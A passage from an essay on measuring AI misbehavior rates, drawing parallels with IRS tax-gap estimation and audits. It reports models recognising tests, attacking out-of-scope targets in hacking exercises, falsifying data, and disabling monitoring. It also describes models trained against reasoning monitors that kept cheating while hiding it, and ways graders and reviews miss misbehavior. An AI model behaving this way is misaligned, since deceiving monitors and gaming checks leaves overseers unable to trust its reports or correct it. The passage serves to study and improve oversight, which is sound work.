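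Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 20 on the new model's own conversations and 30 on the old model's. The simulated environment lowers the estimate by a factor of 2, and the change in traffic raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A fairly accurate forecast can therefore contain two larger errors that partly cancel, and fixing only one of them can make the forecast worse.

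Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's, a problem they have since corrected.

This hasn't removed the problem. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and still found a median error of 1.5-fold, with several errors too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also reported that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. So the final step of the method failed on the next model after the study. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old simulation and running it again after release, much as the IRS ran its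 old and new sampling methods on the same year's returns.

Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, but the study was an easy test because all the conversations came from the same chat product within about eight months. A model with a new tool could attract very different requests that old conversations wouldn't contain. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, which may help with gradual changes but not sudden ones.

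Because the study left out business accounts, the API and temporary chats, it also doesn't show how accurate forecasts for that traffic would be.

### Tests that models recognize

Deployment simulation may also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For each type of traditional test, the model labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records as tests. It also labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

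A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and some of the tests were ordinary math and coding benchmarks. The model's written reasoning is better evidence. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three of the study's measures of awareness.

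Evaluation awareness can distort red-team figures even when testers do everything else right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the scenarios it believes are real and 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8 percent. If the next model recognizes 95 percent and is otherwise identical, they will measure about 1.5 percent, and the new model will seem about twice as safe because it recognizes more tests.

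Tests can also overstate misbehavior, because a model may act recklessly if it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises run by AISI. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Even if Astra thought the targets were simulated, the behavior isn't necessarily harmless, because models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulations.

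Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a similar difficulty with Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

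These figures may also understate Astra's evaluation awareness because they rely on its written reasoning. Transformer, a news outlet, notes that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did. Anthropic likewise reports that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized".

Models may before long recognize even simulated conversations as tests. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models.

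### Simulating agents that use tools

Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or modify files, databases and websites, which have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model play the part of the tools. When the new model runs a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

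- the original conversation, including its tool responses
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulations were, researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the four aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. This was only one judge, and the tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, so another judge might notice more differences. In OpenAI's later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, judges picked the simulated version about 42 percent of the time.

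The original conversation also helps least when the new model does something the old one never tried. If the new model searches for passwords in a folder that the old model never opened, the simulator may have to generate the folder's contents without any record of them. New kinds of misbehavior are likely to involve such departures, so a simulation that is realistic on average could still be unrealistic in the cases that matter most.

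The forecasts have passed one rough check. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious violations more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work. It defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. When employees began using the model, monitoring found increases similar in size to those predicted.

Astra was forecast to misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both models on the same 54,218 tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 percent) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135 percent). Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

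Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the gap either, at least not the kind that appears in the model's reasoning. Suppose Astra behaved perfectly in the 9.6 percent of tasks where it showed awareness. If it had instead misbehaved in them at its usual rate, the total would have risen only from 34 to about 38. Awareness could account for the gap only if it were concentrated in the riskiest tasks or often went unmentioned. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

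OpenAI cautions that these figures come from its own employees' work and don't directly measure safety for outside users. Employees' tasks differ from the public's, and the simulation used only past tasks whose files OpenAI could recover.

### Forecasts by outsiders

An auditor outside the company cannot read its users' conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats.

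Williams and colleagues reran 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting misbehavior rates with the real ones. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to decide a close comparison between two models.

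Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, although OpenAI's graders use it to detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

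Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat was much worse for predicting misbehavior rates in six categories related to tool use, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were just a greeting. Researchers can't use old chats to estimate how often an agent will misuse a database. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer conversations that involve tool use, which companies could check against their private data.

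WildChat, a public collection of conversations, lets anyone give the same prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ranking these eleven by the WildChat results and by the Petri scores gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs of models.

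Such close agreement is surprising, since ordinary chats contain few high-stakes situations. It may mean that a model's everyday behavior predicts its behavior when the stakes are much higher. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, that appear in ordinary chats too. In that case, the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior.

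The ranking also depends on an OpenAI model's judgments of misalignment, which might favor other OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

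## Keeping the measurement sound after developers act on it

Developers measure misbehavior to reduce it, but doing so can make the next measurement wrong. A developer who learns that its model often lies about using tools will probably collect examples, train the model on them, and measure the rate again. The second figure can be far too low even if reviewers read as many conversations as before and use the same grader.

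### Testing a new model on the old one's failures

Developers often save the prompts on which a model failed and use them to test the next model, as OpenAI does with its challenging prompts. But a model's output is partly random, so some of the original failures happened by chance.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. It will fail on about 1,000 of them. If the developer turns those 1,000 into a test and runs the same model again, it will fail on about 100. The failure rate seems to have dropped from 100 to 10 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because chance contributed to the first result.

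The effect is smaller when some prompts are much harder than others. If an unchanged model fails on each prompt with probability *p*, its expected failure rate on its own past failures is

(average of *p*²)/(average of *p*).

Suppose a model fails 82 percent of the time on 1,000 of the prompts and 2 percent of the time on the other 9,000, for an overall failure rate of 10 percent. If the unchanged model is rerun on only the prompts it failed, it will fail about 68 percent of the time. A developer who expected it to fail every time would wrongly conclude that failures had fallen by about a third.

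Rerunning the old model on the test gives a fairer baseline, but the test is still unfair to the old model because the prompts come from its weak points. Suppose a new model also fails on 10 percent of all the prompts, but its 1,000 hard prompts are all ones on which the old model rarely failed. The new model will fail only 3.6 percent of the time on the old failures, so it will look nearly 19 times as safe as the old model even though their overall failure rates are the same.

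Rerunning old failures is still a good way to check whether known problems have come back. But to estimate how often a model misbehaves, the developer needs prompts chosen without looking at how the old or new model did on them.

Regression to the mean also makes fixes look more effective than they are when developers work on whichever category looks worst. Suppose monthly reviews find an average of 10 cases in each of 20 categories, and the true rates never change. Each month's highest count will average about 16. If the developer tries a fix for that category, the count will probably fall to about 10 the next month, a drop of nearly 40 percent, even if the fix does nothing. To find out whether the fix works, the developer can apply it to a random half of the traffic and compare the two halves over the same month.

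### Training on the cases that reviewers found

In the invented population, 10,000 random reviews find about 25 of the 2,495 bad conversations. Suppose the developer trains the model until it responds well in all 25, but the training changes nothing else. The model will still misbehave in about 2,470 conversations per million, or 0.25 percent. Yet if the developer reruns the same 10,000 conversations, reviewers will find nothing wrong. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the misbehavior rate at 0.03 percent, about an eighth of the true rate. The rule doesn't apply because the sample is no longer random for the retrained model.

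Training usually carries over to similar conversations, which is why developers do it. If 15 of the 25 cases are false claims of having run a test, training on them may well reduce such claims everywhere. It is less likely to help with kinds of misbehavior that the sample didn't contain.

The sign of this problem is a large gap between the misbehavior rate on conversations used in training and the rate on new ones. Developers can guard against it by drawing a new random sample after training, but that can be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.25 to 0.125 percent, a developer needs to review a simple random sample of about 19,000 conversations from each model. With much smaller samples, the developer often won't be able to tell whether a fix worked.

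Choosing between versions of a model can bias the measured rate of misbehavior even if nobody trains on the sample. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions, each of which truly misbehaves in 0.25 percent of conversations, and reviews 10,000 random conversations with each. The version with the fewest bad conversations will have about 18 on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes a rate of 0.18 percent, the published rate will be too low by more than a quarter. The developer could remove this bias by drawing a new sample from the chosen version after making the choice.

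Once a figure is final, the developer can still use the cases that random reviewers found for training, as long as the next figure comes from a new sample. The IRS similarly trains its risk score on old research audits and measures later years with new ones.

### Training against the grader

A developer can also train a model to avoid whatever the grader flags. This may teach the model to behave better or to misbehave in ways the grader misses.

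Suppose a model misbehaves in 2,500 of a million conversations, and the grader catches 2,000 of them. After training, the model behaves properly in 900 of those 2,000, misbehaves as before in 500, and misbehaves in a less obvious way in the other 600.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations the grader catches | 2,000 | 500 |
| Bad conversations the grader misses | 500 | 1,100 |
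| All bad conversations | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 31% |

The training reduced misbehavior by 36 percent, but the grader's count fell by 75 percent. Correcting for the grader's misses with the old sensitivity of 80 percent makes little difference, because the estimate is still only 625 bad conversations when there are really 1,600.

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers penalized models during training when a monitor flagged their written reasoning, for instance because it contained a plan to cheat on a coding task. The penalties sometimes reduced cheating at first, but with enough of this training, some models kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The monitor then flagged these models less often and became less useful for catching other misbehavior too.

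Developers' ordinary training can create similar pressure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, has a section on how training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that section in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Exposing reasoning to that pressure makes reasoning that shows no misbehavior weaker evidence of good behavior, though it doesn't prove that any model learned to hide its reasoning.

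A safeguard against this problem is to keep one grader for measurement only, and never use it to train a model or choose between versions. That grader should also be built on a different model from the training grader. Freezing the grader makes figures comparable across releases but doesn't solve the problem, because the model being measured can still change.

People should also keep reading random conversations that the grader didn't flag. In the example, reading 10,000 of them would turn up about 5 bad conversations before training and 11 after. If the grader were still missing bad conversations at the same rate, reviewers would find 11 or more only about 1 percent of the time. An increase like this while flags are falling is a strong sign that the model has learned to misbehave in ways the grader misses.

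A grader can also stop working on part of the traffic. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse. In a chart of flagged conversations, a gap like that could look like an improvement. Developers can catch such gaps sooner by regularly sending planted cases through every product the grader is supposed to cover.

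### How taxpayers respond to audits

Taxpayers also adapt to inspection. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The IRS had audited the 2014 returns of more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by mail. It compared the tax the audited people reported in later years with what similar, unaudited people reported.

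| Type of audit | When it began | Later change in reported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Before the next return | 42% increase over two years |
| Face to face | After the next return | 21% increase |
| By mail | Before the next return | 3% decrease in the first year, 6% in the second |
| By mail | After the next return | 26% increase in the first year after the audit |

Face-to-face audits therefore seem to improve reporting, while early mail audits make it slightly worse. About half of all mail audits are early ones, and by 2023 the IRS did around 85 percent of its audits by mail.

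Nobody knows why the early mail audits backfire. One possibility is the "bomb-crater effect", in which people who have just been audited wrongly believe that another audit is very unlikely, like soldiers who shelter in a fresh crater because they think a second bomb won't land there. Many people may also not take a letter seriously. In a survey of taxpayers whom the IRS had audited by mail, most said they had never been audited. Beer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people reported less tax after audits that failed to find their violations.

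These results come from operational audits, so regression to the mean could affect them too. People the IRS audits because they reported unusually little tax one year may have reported more the next year even if they hadn't been audited. The researchers reduced this problem by matching audited and unaudited people on more than 200 variables, including the risk score and returns from earlier years, though matching can't rule out every difference between the groups. They found similar effects for audits of 2010 to 2013 returns.

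Audits may also affect people who are never audited. The preliminary IRS working paper *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a dollar spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 because other taxpayers report more honestly. The range is wide because this effect is hard to separate from other changes over time. The paper compares audit rates with the misreporting found in research audits, allowing three years for news of a change in audit rates to spread.

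### How far this applies to AI models

Inspection doesn't deter an AI model the way an audit deters a taxpayer. The model pays no fines, and it usually doesn't remember earlier conversations and isn't told that reviewers have read them. We therefore can't use the percentages from the tax studies to estimate how much inspection would change a model's behavior.

The finding about audits that miss violations has a rough equivalent in training. If a model cheats on a task and gets a high reward because the grader missed it, training makes cheating more likely. A weak inspection during training can therefore do more harm than giving no reward for that task.

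Evaluation awareness is a model's closest equivalent to a taxpayer's sense of audit risk. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Random review of real traffic gives some protection, because reviewers can draw the sample after the conversations have ended, so the model can't behave well only in the conversations they will read. If it behaves well everywhere because it expects monitoring everywhere, the measured rate is still correct for that traffic.

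The protection fails where the model's input indicates that nobody will review its output. For example, a business customer might write in its system prompt that the provider keeps no records. The model could misbehave more often for that customer, and a sample of the provider's other traffic wouldn't show it. The developer would have to leave such customers out of the published claim or arrange a separate review with their consent.

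The people who build the model respond to inspection much more like taxpayers. They know what the reviewers count, and they may want a release to go ahead. Suppose reviewers find 55 bad conversations in 10,000, the developer's limit is 0.5 percent, and 10 of the 55 are borderline. If the team persuades the reviewers not to count those 10, the rate falls from 0.55 to 0.45 percent and the model passes. Each of the 10 decisions may be defensible, but the team had no reason to dispute borderline cases that the reviewers had called harmless.

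Reviewers can guard against this by settling the definition before they draw the sample, and by judging borderline cases without knowing how close the count is to the limit. They also should not report to the team whose release depends on the result.

### The tax gap figure that never came out

The public can't use a sound figure if the organization that produced it doesn't release it. The IRS had planned to publish its tax gap estimate for 2023 in fall 2025. According to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026), Andrew Duehren of The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had held it up. On November 17, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the economist Paul Krugman saw no indication of when, if ever, it would appear. The $606 billion in that title is the net gap for 2022, after late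 payments and enforcement.

Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, prefers to concentrate on what he calls the "addressable tax gap", presumably the part of the gap that the agency thinks it can do something about. According to Bell, Bisignano told staff by email that Vincent LaPadula, a recent hire from JPMorgan Chase, would lead this work.

An addressable gap could be useful for planning, but it would be a poor replacement for the full gap. If the IRS lost most of the specialists who can audit complicated partnerships, it might decide that tax evaded through partnerships is no longer addressable, and the gap would shrink because enforcement had weakened. An AI developer that counted only "fixable" misbehavior could similarly lower its rate by giving up on the hardest problems. An organization that adopts a new definition should publish the old figure beside the new one for at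 least a few reporting periods.

Critics see the delay as a way to hide the effects of staff cuts. Brookings' *The IRS Spotlight* reports that the IRS has lost more than a quarter of its workforce since January 2025 and that enforcement revenue fell by nearly $5 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Krugman argues that nobody can judge how the cuts affected the agency without a newer estimate. But the missing figure is for 2023, before the cuts, so publishing it wouldn't show their effects, as Bell acknowledges. It would mainly provide a more recent baseline for judging later years.

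The delay matters more if it becomes permanent, because no one can tell from falling enforcement revenue alone whether people are evading more tax or the IRS is auditing less. People who use the estimate already work with old numbers. When GAO expressed its September 2026 estimate of tax fraud as a share of all tax owed, it had to use the 2022 total.

It isn't clear why the administration held back the figure, and readers shouldn't assume that it is either bad or harmless. An organization can avoid raising suspicion by setting a release date before it has the result and letting someone who isn't responsible for the performance being measured decide whether to publish.

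### What outside reviewers can see and say

AI companies have more control over their figures than the IRS has over its own, because no body like Congress or the GAO routinely examines their records. Risk reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much access to the evidence can matter. These reviews assess arguments about catastrophic risk and don't estimate a misbehavior rate, but both tasks depend on how well the company monitors its models.

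In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) broadly agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

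The reviewers had read a nonpublic version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could have followed the argument carefully and still trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring in this case, but if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it was willing to accept, just as targeted audits cover only the returns that looked suspicious.

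Anthropic announced a different arrangement five days before the review came out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR will publish its results. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops and can use internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto, he writes, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

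Deeper access can also mean more confidential information to redact. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact for this assessment as covering any nonpublic information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories announced in October.

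METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. That is much better than leaving the evidence out without saying so, though readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that it admits has several plausible interpretations.

Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company in ways that a single rating would hide. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review (May 2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

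Preparing data for outsiders can also expose mistakes before the outsiders read it. Anthropic was putting together files for METR when it found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

In the wider scan that followed, an automated first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found all four known incidents again. This result is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan would catch most incidents, because a scan that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so other kinds of incident could be harder to detect.

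A misbehavior rate should be easier to publish than a full risk assessment, because the sample size, selection probabilities and grader's error rates reveal very little about how to build a better model. User privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but outside reviewers can read a random subset under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they disagree with the company's labels. A company that withholds even the counts as trade secrets should have to explain what a competitor could learn from them.

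### A checklist for published rates

The table lists what to look for in a published misbehavior rate. The population and the selection probabilities come first because a reader can often adjust for a grader's errors or a changed definition, but can't work out a rate from cases chosen in an unknown way. If the publisher doesn't give an answer, the reader should treat it as unknown rather than assume a favorable one.

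| Check | What the publisher should state | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The product, the dates, the misbehavior counted, and whether the rate is per reply, conversation or user | A percentage of "interactions" with no further description |
| Selection probabilities | Each case's chance of selection, saved at the time of the draw, and the weights used | Cases came from flags, complaints or an earlier model's failures |
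| Exclusions | Which traffic is missing and how much of the total it makes up | Business customers or long agent tasks are absent without explanation |
| Grader error | Sensitivity and specificity for this model after its final training, with their uncertainty | The error rates come from an older model, or the developer trained this one against the same grader |
| Frozen definitions | The date when the definition was fixed, and results under both versions if it has changed | The rate improved just as the definition became narrower |
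| Separate budget | The number of random reviews, who pays for them, and whether training used any of the sampled cases first | Random reviews shrink whenever targeted work needs more staff |
| Access and publication | Who outside the company saw the data, who could block or redact the result, and when the release date was set | The developer decided whether to publish after seeing the figure |
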